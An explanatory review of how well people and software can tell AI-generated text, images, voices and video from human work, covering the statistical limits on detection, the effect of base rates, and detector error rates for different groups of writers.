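# Human-verification checks when AI-generated content is indistinguishable from human content

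## What the checks are meant to establish

A human-verification check is any procedure meant to establish that a human made some content or is behind an account or action. Websites used such checks long before generative AI, mostly to block automated sign-ups and spam. They matter more now because AI systems produce text, photographs, voices and video that many people cannot reliably tell from human work, and because the same systems can run accounts that hold conversations. The checks differ considerably in how they work and how often they err. They are also meant to establish different things, and much confusion about them comes from treating evidence of one thing as evidence of another.

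### Five questions about one review

Take an invented but ordinary case. A shopping site shows a five-star review of an electric kettle, with four sentences of praise, a photograph of the kettle on a kitchen counter, and a "verified" badge beside the account's name. A shopper, or the site, might want to know five things:

1. Did an AI make the content? (The text and the photograph may have different answers.)
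2. Where did the file come from? Which camera or program produced the photograph, and who has altered it since?
3. Is a human operating the account?
4. Is it one human with one account, or does the same person also post as thirty other customers?
5. Is the content true?

A buyer who finds it hard to write in English may give her notes to a chatbot and post the AI-written review it produces, which is entirely true. A friend of the seller may write a false review of a kettle he has never used, but because he writes every word himself and posts from his only account, questions one, three and four all get the reassuring answer.

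A real photograph may still come from somebody else's listing. Merchants quoted in *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce* (2026) run reverse image searches on customers' photographs to catch reused pictures. A freshly generated image has no earlier copy to find, so a clean search result does not rule out AI generation.

Questions three and four can also have different answers. When one person types reviews for thirty accounts, a human writes every review, but the accounts don't belong to thirty different people. This is a Sybil attack, in which one actor runs many accounts that pass for different people. Conversely, an AI agent (an AI system that acts on websites and services by itself, for a user or an operator) can post from a real customer's only account.

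The badge's meaning depends on the site. The account holder may have confirmed a phone number, shown a passport or bought the kettle. These are all facts about the account at an earlier time, and none of them establishes who or what wrote the four sentences. The answer to one question can make an answer to another more or less likely. For example, a site that traces thirty glowing reviews to one phone has good reason to doubt the praise. But a site that treats AI authorship as proof of dishonesty will delete the first buyer's review and keep the one by the seller's friend.

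### True positives, false positives and the base rate

A check on the first question can go wrong in two directions, so a single accuracy figure hides a lot. The true positive rate is the share of AI-made items that the check correctly reports as AI-made. The false positive rate is the share of human-made items that it wrongly reports as AI-made. A check that called everything AI-made would have a perfect true positive rate and be useless, because its false positive rate would also be 100%. The same holds at any level: where the two rates are equal, the verdict carries no information. (Checks on people have the same two kinds of error, letting a machine through and turning a human away.)

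The third number is the base rate, the share of all items checked that are AI-made. Results from real readers can illustrate its effect. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) gave articles to five people who often write with language models. On articles by OpenAI's GPT-4o, these readers had an average true positive rate of 92.7% and a false positive rate of about 4%. Suppose they read 1,000 articles.

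- If half are AI-made, they correctly flag about 464 and wrongly flag 20, so 96% of their accusations are right.
- If one in ten is AI-made, they correctly flag 93 and wrongly flag 36, and 72% are right.
- If one in a hundred is AI-made, they correctly flag 9 and wrongly flag 40, and four accusations in five fall on a human author.

The readers are equally skilled in all three cases. Most experiments use a roughly even split of human and AI-generated material, which makes a check look better than it will when it is later used on mostly human material.

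Sites seldom know their own base rate, and published estimates often measure something else. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) cites a British government study which found that at least one in ten product reviews on third-party shopping platforms is probably fake. That study counted as fake any review that does not reflect a genuine experience, including those written by paid humans, so its estimate applies to the fifth question and cannot be used as a base rate for the first.

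### How well people can tell unaided

Few of the checks would be needed if people could answer these questions by looking. The closest test of the third question is the imitation game that Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In its three-party form, an interrogator exchanges text messages with a human and a machine at the same time, then decides which is human. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran this version with 284 students and paid online participants, who played 1,023 games of up to five minutes.

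If the interrogators guessed at random, the machine would win half the time. When instructed to play an introverted young person who uses slang, GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B won 56%. When instructed only to pass as human, they won 36% and 38%. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s used as a control, won 23%, so the interrogators were paying at least some attention.

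Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, added a replication with 205 people in which every game lasted 15 minutes rather than five. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, Llama 56% and ELIZA 17%. Neither knowledge of language models nor frequent chatbot use predicted who judged well. Questions about the weather or human experiences worked worst. Interrogators who typed nonsense or tried to override the model's instructions did best, though it is unclear whether these tactics helped or better judges happened to choose them.

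A smaller language does not seem to offer much protection. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports 36 games in which Finnish participants were expected to beat chance. The judges ended up right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times.

Results for written content are similar, with one large exception. Meng and colleagues showed 300 British adults 25 real Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products and 25 written by OpenAI's o1, which had been told to include slang and typing errors. The participants were right 50.8% of the time. They were too suspicious of positive reviews and especially likely to mistake fake negative ones for real. In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) paired real Reddit discussions with generated ones. Their 203 participants picked the human thread in 66% of pairs when GPT-4o had generated the other, and in 56% when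 Llama 3 70B had. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgements of news articles from 1,054 people, covering six language models, and found that people could not reliably tell generated articles from human ones, even when the model was small and open.

The five frequent users of language models in the study by Russell and colleagues are an exception. Across 300 articles, half by human writers and half by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1-pro, their majority vote was wrong once. Four people who did not use language models for writing did about as well as chance, with a true positive rate of 57% and a false positive rate of 52%. This seems to conflict with Jones and Bergen's finding that chatbot experience made no difference. The most likely explanation is that the five experts read whole articles at their own pace, while Jones and Bergen's interrogators saw chat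 messages of at most 300 characters. The expert result also comes from only five people, four of whom the researchers recruited because they resembled an early top scorer. One of the five detected only 17% of the articles by o1-pro, which came out during the study.

Studies of images disagree more sharply. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people judged deliberately difficult Midjourney pictures and real photographs and were right 54% of the time. In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* (Kramer, Jones and colleagues, 2025), 110 people judged faces of invented people made with ChatGPT (GPT-4o) and were right 43% of the time, which is worse than guessing. But *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) found a mean accuracy of 85.2% among 1,664 people who judged portraits by GPT-4o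 and Google's Imagen 3. A reanalysis of the same experiment, *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), puts accuracy on the GPT-4o portraits alone at 80.4%.

Both teams took their real faces from the same public collection of photographs, so something else must explain the gap in accuracy. Kramer and colleagues adjusted the colour, contrast and blur of each synthetic face by hand until it resembled its real counterpart. Kim and Kim's more accurate participants relied on skin texture and a painting-like look, which such adjustment may well remove. Neither team tested this explanation, and the image generator behind ChatGPT may also have differed between the studies. If the explanation is right, the higher figure applies to unedited images, and anyone with a free image editor can bring accuracy closer to the lower one. Kim and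 Kim's participants also did worse on phones than on computers, and on phones accuracy fell by about 0.6 percentage points with each year of age. In *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces*, Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico (2026) cropped faces to a greyscale oval and still found 65% accuracy among 54 people.

The kettle review combines words and a picture, which may help the shopper. In *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content* (2025), participants were far better at telling AI from human social media posts when the posts had visuals as well as text. Their sensitivity score, where zero means no discrimination, was 2.83 for posts with both and 0.87 for text alone. An unbiased judge who saw equal numbers of AI and human posts would be correct roughly 92% of the time at the higher score and 67% at the lower.

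For voices, the largest study is Müller and Choong's *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026). (Müller is also affiliated with Resemble AI, which sells synthetic speech.) In a public online game, 1,768 people judged clips from 138 speech systems and from real speakers. They caught 71.2% of the fakes, close to the 72.9% in a 2021 study with the same interface, but only 61.3% of those from commercial systems. They accepted 64.1% of the real speech as real, down from 72.7% in the 2021 study. People also do badly at the separate task of recognising a particular speaker. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) cites an experiment in which listeners took a clone for the real person about 80% of the time. In simulated scam calls, the listeners in *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) scored below chance on average.

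In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) tested whether people could spot clips from the newest video generators. An estimated 118 student volunteers watched muted five-second clips of a person speaking, made by seven generators that included Google's Veo 3.1 and Kling 3.0. They caught 52.6% of the fakes, which Shykula and colleagues call barely above chance. But they called only 24.0% of the real clips fake, so they were better at telling the two apart than that description suggests. They could barely distinguish real clips from those that the LTX 2.3 model had animated from a real first frame, calling 25.2% of the latter fake. *Synthetic Realities* (2026), with 87 participants and the generators Veo 3, LTX Video and Wan VACE, found the reverse pattern. Its viewers recognised 79% of clips animated from an image and 43% of those made from text alone, so the two studies give no consistent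 rule for which kind of video is easier to spot.

The studies that report both kinds of error can be set side by side.

| Study | Material | Judges | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues, frequent users | Articles, GPT-4o | 5 | 93% | 4% |
| Russell and colleagues, others | Articles, GPT-4o | 4 | 57% | 52% |
| Kim and Kim | Portraits, GPT-4o and Imagen 3 | 1,664 | 85% | 14% |
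| Sulimani and colleagues | Cropped faces, Generated Photos | 54 | 65% | 35% |
| Kramer and colleagues (model estimates) | Adjusted faces, GPT-4o | 110 | 20% | 38% |
| Müller and Choong | Voices, 138 systems | 1,768 | 71% | 36% |
| Shykula and colleagues | Video, seven generators | about 118 | 53% | 24% |
| *Synthetic Realities* | Video, three generators | 87 | 57% | 36% |

Every group except the five frequent users wrongly flagged at least about one in seven human-made items. A shopping site that let ordinary visitors vote out suspicious reviews would probably lose many honest ones. Examining the content more closely would not help with the second and fourth questions, because a photograph does not show who took it and a review does not show how many other accounts its writer runs.

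### Checks on content and checks on people

Checks on content examine a text or a file. A detector is software that estimates from the content alone whether an AI made it, without relying on a mark placed there in advance. Mathematical limits partly determine how well any detector can work. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that the generator puts into its output and that someone with the key can detect. Content Credentials, which use a technical standard called C2PA, are a cryptographically signed record, attached to a file, of how the file was made and edited. A label tells readers or viewers that AI made or altered the content, and is only as reliable as the detector, watermark, record or personal declaration it is based on.

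Checks on people examine whoever is behind the account. A CAPTCHA is a puzzle or background test meant to be easy for humans and hard for software. Phone verification shows that the account holder can receive a code at a certain number. A liveness check is meant to show that a camera is filming a real, present face rather than a photograph, mask or synthetic video. Identity verification matches a person to a named identity, usually through an official document. A personhood credential is a digital credential, limited to one per person, that shows its holder is a real person without revealing who they are. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (Goldberg, Acosta-Navas and colleagues, 2024) discusses such systems as "proof of humanity" and describes a conflict between privacy, free speech and authenticity. For example, a shopper may reasonably object to showing a passport to post a product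 review.

Neither group of checks tests whether the product is good. Proof of purchase comes closest to doing so, and Meng and colleagues conclude that review systems without trustworthy purchase verification are now vulnerable to mechanised fraud. But a seller can still refund a real buyer in exchange for a five-star review.

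## The statistical limit on telling AI content from human content

Many readers in these experiments did little better than chance, but software can measure things readers overlook. How well any detector could do is partly a mathematical question, and the answer depends on how much AI content differs from human content and how much content the detector can examine. Researchers have worked this out mostly for text, but the same mathematics applies to images and sound.

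### Two sources and their overlap

Suppose every text comes from either a human or an AI source. P_H(x) is the probability that the human source produces a particular text x, and P_A(x) is the probability that the AI source produces it. Nobody could list these probabilities for real prose, but we can assume the detector knows them exactly, because any limit on such a detector also applies to every real one.

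Suppose also that half of all texts come from each source. The best rule is then to name whichever source is more likely to produce x. This rule fails whenever the less likely source was the real one, so each text adds half of the smaller probability to the total error:

lowest possible error = ½ Σ min(P_H(x), P_A(x))

The sum runs over all possible texts and measures how much the two distributions overlap. Total variation distance (TV) measures the opposite, how far they differ:

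TV = ½ Σ |P_H(x) − P_A(x)| = 1 − Σ min(P_H(x), P_A(x))

Substituting the second line into the first gives a lowest possible error of ½(1 − TV). *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) goes through this derivation and explains that the error would be zero only if no text could come from both sources.

Suppose there are only three possible kettle reviews. Humans write "Great kettle" 50% of the time, "Boils fast" 30% and "Lid sticks" 20%. The AI writes them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. The differences are 10, 0 and 10 percentage points, so TV is 0.1. The best detector attributes "Great kettle" to the AI and "Lid sticks" to a human, and it is wrong 45% of the time. Better engineering would not lower that error rate, because the AI's "Great kettle" is word for word the same as the human's.

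### What a given distance permits

A detector usually gives each text a score, and its operator chooses the score above which a text is flagged as AI-made. Raising this threshold flags fewer human texts but misses more AI texts. At any threshold, the true positive rate can exceed the false positive rate by at most TV, because TV is also the largest possible difference between the two sources' probabilities of producing a text in any given set. The texts that score above the threshold are one such set.

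A common summary of performance across all thresholds is the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen AI text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, took the area under the highest curve that TV permits and obtained

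AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

| TV | Lowest error at equal base rates | Highest AUROC | Highest true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45% | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.25 | 37.5% | 0.719 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.89 | 5.5% | 0.994 | 90% |

The last two columns are upper limits, and even the best detector for a particular pair of sources may fall well below them. In the three-review example, the best AUROC is 0.565, and at a 1% false positive rate the detector catches only 1.2% of the AI reviews. The bottom row is the relevant one for accusations. Sadasivan and colleagues suggest that a plagiarism check should catch more than 90% of AI texts and wrongly flag fewer than 1% of human ones. This is possible only if the overlap is below about 11%.

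Their pessimism about the future also assumes that better language models have a smaller total variation distance (TV) from human writing. They tested this on artificial three-token sequences and on four sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019, whose vocabulary they collapsed into five groups so that they could estimate TV. TV fell as the models grew, but this is fairly weak evidence about current systems.

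Ganie (2025), in *Uncertainty in Authorship*, offers a more general argument. Language models learn by reducing their Kullback–Leibler divergence from human text (a measure of how badly one distribution predicts another), and a result called Pinsker's inequality caps TV at the square root of half that divergence. If the divergence goes to zero, so does TV. But it adds up over a text. An average divergence of only 0.01 per token, or word piece, comes to 3 over 300 tokens, and the cap is then about 1.2. Since TV can never exceed 1 anyway, the inequality rules out nothing at that length. Chatbots also go through further training that rewards useful answers, which need not bring their prose any closer to human prose. (A developer can also raise TV on purpose, by adding a watermark.)

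### More text from the same source

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the bound but think it is often applied to the wrong problem. Someone who wants to know whether a bot runs a Twitter account can read hundreds of its posts, so the relevant distance is between whole collections of posts. That distance approaches 1 as the collection grows, provided the TV for a single post is above zero. The number of independent samples needed is on the order of 1/TV² (100 for a TV of 0.1), multiplied by a factor that rises slowly with the accuracy required.

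This is only a rough guide. In the three-review example, bringing both error rates down to 5% takes roughly 120 reviews. A different AI might write exactly as humans do nine times out of ten, and otherwise produce a sentence no human would write. TV is again 0.1, but 29 reviews are enough to catch 95% of such accounts without any false accusations. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2024) explains the difference. When the two sources are equally common, the number of reviews needed depends on the Hellinger divergence, which gives telltale samples more weight than TV does. When one source is rare, the number also depends on the base rate.

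A long text is itself a series of samples. *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models* (2020) already treated detection this way, with an error that falls exponentially as the number of tokens grows. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) adds that, in general, no test can guarantee that the error falls faster.

The reply assumes that the samples are independent and all come from one source, and that the detector is close to the ideal one. Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, provide a good test because they compared detection on single posts with detection on whole accounts. They had language models imitate real Reddit and Telegram users, trained detectors on the results, and tested the detectors on Twitter accounts that included real AI-run bots. The detector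 that was best at identifying accounts had an AUROC of 0.72 on single posts. Averaging its scores over each account's posts raised this to 0.99, and 20 posts per account were enough for about 0.97.

These figures fit the theory reasonably well. An AUROC of 0.72 implies a TV of at least 0.25, so 1/TV² is at most 16. The assumption that posts are independent is more doubtful, because one account's posts share topics and habits, and the second post probably adds less information than the first. If scores followed a bell curve and posts were independent, 20 posts should give an AUROC of about 0.995, and the measured 0.97 would take only about ten posts. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their result to dependent samples, where stronger dependence means more samples are needed.

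Trokhymovych and colleagues also warn that their Twitter bots were easy to detect, because the bots had revealed themselves in their own messages and date from before AI text reached its present quality. In the team's own data, every detector did worse on messages from the larger of the two language models, as Sadasivan and colleagues would expect.

The reply is of little use for a single short post. A new account with one four-sentence review gives a site almost no evidence to combine, and a seller can create the same problem by spreading thirty reviews over thirty accounts. The site could pool the reviews only if it already knew that one person ran all the accounts.

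Mixed authorship also makes detection harder. According to *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025), if a share α of the AI text is human-like, the usable total variation distance between AI and human text shrinks from TV to (1 − α)TV. If half of the AI text is human-like, a detector needs about four times as much text.

Pooling works better when nobody needs a verdict on an individual. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of 44 years of papers from a computing conference, measures shifts in vocabulary across the whole collection because estimates for a population can be stable even when verdicts on single papers are not.

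### Why readers can fail when the distance is large

If a detector or reader has a higher true positive rate than false positive rate, the total variation distance (TV) is at least as large as the gap between them, apart from sampling error. A small gap proves little, because the detector or reader may be looking at the wrong things. On the GPT-4o articles in Russell and colleagues' experiment, the gap was 0.89 for the five frequent users and 0.05 for the other four readers. Testing only those four would have made the articles seem nearly indistinguishable from human writing.

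Simple measurements of a text can also reveal a large distance. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) compared human texts with those of eight open language models in five kinds of English writing. They reduced each text to 14 numbers, such as sentence length, share of punctuation and variety of vocabulary, and fitted a basic statistical classifier. It was right more than 90% of the time overall and 79% for the hardest model, GPT-OSS 120B. With equal numbers of human and AI texts, an accuracy of *a* implies a TV of at least 2*a* − 1, so these results put TV above 0.8 overall and at least at about 0.59 for the hardest model. None of the eight was a leading commercial system, so the distance for those may be smaller.

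The most reliable signs were vocabulary variety, which averaged two standard deviations higher in the AI texts, and how evenly a text uses its different words. People don't normally measure either as they read. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025) cites an experiment in which ChatGPT's stories differed measurably from human ones in vocabulary variety, but readers could not tell them apart. Training seems to help only a little. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites work in which it raised readers' accuracy to about 55%.

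AI editing is harder to detect than AI generation. When Shan and colleagues had models revise human texts, the vocabulary signal became much weaker and the evenness signal reversed. Their 14 numbers were then much less useful for telling the revised texts from untouched human writing. A large TV for text that an AI wrote from scratch therefore doesn't imply a large TV for reviews that buyers draft themselves and ask a chatbot to tidy.

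### Human writing is many distributions

So far P_H has stood for the distribution of all human writing. Schnell objects that no such single distribution exists, because a schoolchild in an exam, a novelist on a fifteenth draft and a scientist writing in a second language produce very different prose. P_A is not a single distribution either, since it changes with the model, the prompt and any later editing.

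Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, works out the consequences for a university that has one essay and does not know how its author normally writes. The inequality from earlier holds for each group of writers separately, with that group's own distance from AI text:

false positive rate for the group ≥ true positive rate − TV for the group

Suppose one student in ten writes within a total variation distance (TV) of 0.05 of AI output, and a detector catches 80% of AI essays. The detector must then wrongly flag at least 75% of those students' honest essays. Its false positive rate across all students is therefore at least 7.5%, or about 750 false accusations if 10,000 students each hand in an honest essay. If only one student in a hundred writes this way, the group may add as little as 0.75 percentage points to the overall rate. A vendor could then truthfully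 report a false positive rate below 1% even though the detector flags three out of four honest essays from that group.

Protecting every student also limits how many AI essays a detector can catch. If no student may face a false positive rate above 1%, and the student whose writing is closest to the AI's is at a distance of 0.05 from it, the detector can catch at most 6% of AI essays, even if AI models never improve.

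The argument is mathematically sound, but nobody has measured the distances it needs, and Garland presents the numbers as illustrations. Garland argues from estimates of 0.2 to 0.4 for human writing as a whole that some individuals could plausibly be closer than 0.1 to AI text. This inference is weaker than it looks because, as the paper's appendix notes, the distance for a pooled group is never larger than the average distance of its members, so a typical individual may well be further from AI text than the group is. The version of the argument for groups avoids this problem because it uses the pooled distance directly. A classifier's failure cannot prove that this distance is small, so Garland recommends running the detector on essays that people in each group are known to have written, separately for each type of assignment.

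The best-known evidence of unequal errors comes from a 2023 experiment by Liang and colleagues, which Schnell recounts. Seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated. After ChatGPT enriched the essays' vocabulary, the figure fell to 11.6%, so AI involvement made them look more human. Garland treats this experiment as an example of the structural limit, but it may mostly reflect poor detectors. Schnell also cites Jiang and colleagues, who built detectors specifically for essays from a graduate admissions test and reported near-perfect separation, with no disadvantage for non-native writers. At least in that setting, the distance between human and AI writing must have been large for both native and non-native writers.

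In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 detectors on manuscripts that non-native academics had written before ChatGPT existed. False positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the detector. They then compared each manuscript with a version corrected by a professional human editor. The editing raised the false positive rate of one detector, Fast-DetectGPT, from 25% to 32% and lowered that of another, MAGE, from 17% to 8%. The author and the content were the same in both versions, so the detectors were responding at least partly to style.

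*Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of Russian texts, points out that anyone can write in a formal register or follow a rigid template, and that some differences between demographic groups may really reflect the conditions in which their members usually write. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), the detection company Turnitin reported a significant gap between native and non-native writers only for texts of under 300 words. *BAID* (2025) found that even detectors with good overall scores can have trouble with dialect and informal English.

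### What a flag is worth

The base rate matters for a detector's flags just as it does for readers' accusations. Bayes' rule puts the effect into a formula, with b as the base rate:

probability that a flag is right = (b × true positive rate) / (b × true positive rate + (1 − b) × false positive rate)

A detector can have a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% only if TV is at least 0.89. The table shows the results when such a detector checks 10,000 reviews. The last column shows the best possible result at the same false positive rate if TV is 0.1, in which case a detector can catch at most 11% of AI reviews.

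| Base rate | AI reviews flagged | Human reviews flagged | Flags that are right | Flags that are right if TV = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% | at most 10% |
| 5% | 450 | 95 | 83% | at most 37% |
| 50% | 4,500 | 50 | 99% | at most 92% |

When half of the reviews are AI-made, the detector also misses 500 of them, and about one in eleven of the reviews it passes is AI-made.

The percentages in the table apply to the average writer. If the base rate is 5% and the false positive rate for some group is 10% instead of 1%, a flag on a review from that group is right only 32% of the time, compared with 83% overall, and the moderator's screen doesn't show the difference.

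A detector that reports "98% AI-generated" has not necessarily done this calculation. Schnell lists several other things the number could be, including a rescaled model score or the share of sentences that look AI-made. Even if it is meant as a probability, it assumes a base rate, often taken from a test collection in which half of the texts were AI-made. For a detector calibrated on such a collection, a score of 98% corresponds to odds of 49 to 1. On a site where one review in a hundred is AI-made, the same evidence gives a probability of about 33%.

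## Detectors for text, images and video

A detector analyzes only the text or file itself. Most text detectors either measure how predictable the words are to a language model or use a classifier trained on human and AI examples. Image and video detectors also use classifiers, and some look for traces left by the generator or for physically impossible details.

### Measuring how predictable the words are

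A language model gives every possible next word (strictly, token) a probability, and a chatbot mostly picks words with high probabilities. The simplest detection method, according to *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), is to run a finished text through such a model and average the logarithms of the probabilities it gives to the words in the text. A high average suggests that AI wrote the text.

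Detectors often express the result as perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model was choosing between at each step. If four successive words had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, the perplexity would be about 2.8. If the last word were more surprising, with a probability of 1/1,000, the perplexity would rise to about 11. A related measure, burstiness, measures how much a text varies. 张 (2026) explains in *AI与人*, an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, that people tend to mix long and short sentences, while AI tends to write sentences of uniform length.

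Abdali, Anarfi and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding the AI Pen*, describe a refinement that tests how small changes in wording affect a passage's probability under the model. An AI passage tends to be near a peak of that probability, so the changes usually lower it, whereas changes to a human passage can raise or lower it. They also describe searching a database of earlier AI output for close matches, but consider this impractical because the database would have to be huge and constantly updated.

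Predictability scores need no training examples, but plenty of human prose is predictable too, including formal academic writing and the work of people with a limited English vocabulary. This predictability probably explains many of the false positives that Liang and colleagues found among non-native writers in 2023. According to 张, some universities stopped or restricted their use of detectors because of such errors.

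### Classifiers trained on matched texts

The alternative is to train a neural network on human and AI texts until it can tell them apart. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) collected such texts for *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*. They took 4,000 abstracts that the journal *PNAS* published before ChatGPT existed and had 23 language models rewrite them. Each model reduced an abstract to its key points, then wrote a new abstract from those.

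To build a detector, the researchers trained RoBERTa, a small language model, to distinguish 3,164 human abstracts from AI rewrites of them, one per abstract. Because both texts in a pair report the same research, the detector has to learn style rather than topic. The researchers then set the threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of a separate set of human abstracts. A detector typically caught 99.9% of new rewrites by the same model that had produced its training rewrites.

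Pangram, a commercial detector that has come first in several recent comparisons, uses the same idea on a larger scale. Its developers have language models write a close "mirror" of each human text and train the detector on both. They also look for human texts that it still labels as AI-generated and train it again on those. Epoch AI, a research institute, notes that the company credits this step for its low false positive rate. Accounts of how its competitor GPTZero works differ. Epoch AI describes it as relying on perplexity and burstiness, but *Policies Permitting LLM Use* describes a neural classifier trained on large collections of human and AI text.

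Trained classifiers rarely show which features led to a verdict. Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, has called his product essentially a black box, according to The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing*.

General-purpose chatbots can now also detect AI-written text and give reasons for their judgments. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested 72 language models by giving them a document and a written instruction, with no examples and no web access. In 2024, GPT-4o correctly judged who wrote the prose 55% of the time, which is close to guessing. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 94%. GPT-6.1 Sol was almost as accurate and cost $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with $376 for Pangram. The models' reasons can still be bad. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must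 be human because it mentioned a date before 2022. On texts that an AI had written from human ideas, its accuracy fell from 80% to 35% when it used this argument.

### How often current text detectors are wrong

Vendors advertise accuracy above 99%. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports claims of 99.98% from Pangram and 99.39% from GPTZero. Independent tests support roughly this level of accuracy for unedited English texts of a few hundred words that a chatbot wrote from a simple prompt.

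Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, novels, résumés and product reviews, and matching passages by four AI models. Epoch AI used 495 human passages of about 500 words by 99 authors, and output from the newer Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Desai and colleagues pooled 24 public collections, with 9,687 English documents they trusted to be human. (One of their co-authors works for Pangram.)

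| Evaluation | Detector | False positive rate | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas, threshold 0.5 | Pangram | 0% | 97–99% |
| | GPTZero | 0.7% | 97–99.8% |
| | Originality.ai | 0.1% | 63–97% |
| Epoch AI, simple prompts | Pangram 3.3.2 | 0% | 100% |
| | GPTZero | 0% | 99% |
| | Originality.ai | 4% | 99.7% |
| Desai and colleagues | Pangram 4.1 | at most 0.01% | 97% |
| | Gemini 4 Carbon | 0.01% | 97% |
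| Nakajima and Mizuno, rewritten abstracts | Pangram 3.3.2 | 0.02% | 20–94% |

Where a row shows a range, the result depends on which AI model wrote the text.

A detector that makes no errors on 495 passages could still have a true error rate of up to about 0.6%, or somewhat higher here because each author supplied five passages. Larger samples give more convincing evidence: Pangram wrongly flagged one of Nakajima and Mizuno's 5,000 human abstracts and none of Desai and colleagues' 9,687 documents. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), it flagged two of 20,100 web pages used as a human control group.

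The gap of 97 percentage points between the true-positive and false-positive rates means that the total variation distance between the human and AI texts in these collections is at least 0.97. So the convergence that Sadasivan and colleagues predicted has not happened for the prose current models write by default. At these rates, about 99% of flags would be correct even if only one text in a hundred were AI-generated.

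Detector results call for some caution because researchers can only be sure that a text is human if it predates ChatGPT. The control texts are therefore mostly old, and detector companies may have trained on some of them. People may also have started to write more like chatbots since ChatGPT's release. Desai and colleagues ran Gemini 4 Carbon on 812 news articles published after the models' release, all of which Pangram had labelled human. It flagged 0.5% of them, but nobody knows whether those flags were errors.

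The other reason is that each result applies only to the product tested. In Epoch AI's test, 16 of Originality.ai's 19 false positives were fiction, about one in ten of the fiction passages. In an Authors Guild test that The Decoder reported in August 2026, some detectors correctly identified all the human writing, while others failed on every text.

A low error rate also cannot settle a disputed case. Jessica (2026), in *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?*, reports that Pangram scores a story that won a Commonwealth short story prize as 100% AI. According to Desai and colleagues, the author was later cleared of misconduct, and the story then won the overall prize.

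### Non-native writers and other languages

Liang and colleagues' false positive rate of 61.3% describes detectors from 2023 and should not be applied to the current leaders. Later evidence is encouraging but thin. *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud* (Whitcomb, 2026) describes a test in which the blogger Cremieux ran Pangram on 150 articles that the *Pan African Review* published before 2024. Pangram flagged none of them, which counts against the claim that the careful English of many African writers looks like AI. But published articles differ from English learners' exam essays. Garland cites a 2026 evaluation by Hadra and colleagues for institutions that teach English learners, which still found detectors "unsuitable as authoritative arbiters of authorship".

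张 points out that non-native writers may also be flagged more often because they use AI to translate or polish their work. In those cases, the detector has correctly identified AI use, even if the rules allowed it.

Detectors miss more AI-generated text in languages other than English. Pangram 4 caught 70.8% of the AI texts in the non-English benchmark used in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, and an open detector caught 36.3%.

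### New models, short texts and unusual material

Nakajima and Mizuno also tested detectors on language models newer than those they were trained on. Detectors trained only on a company's earlier models caught at least 85% of rewrites by 18 of the 20 later models, but only 26.6% of those by GPT-5 and 3.8% of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer. The vocabulary of these two models differed most from that of their predecessors.

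To cover every model at once, the researchers ran 23 specialised detectors side by side and flagged any abstract that set off at least one. This wrongly flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. A single detector trained on all 23 models wrongly flagged only 0.8%, but it missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

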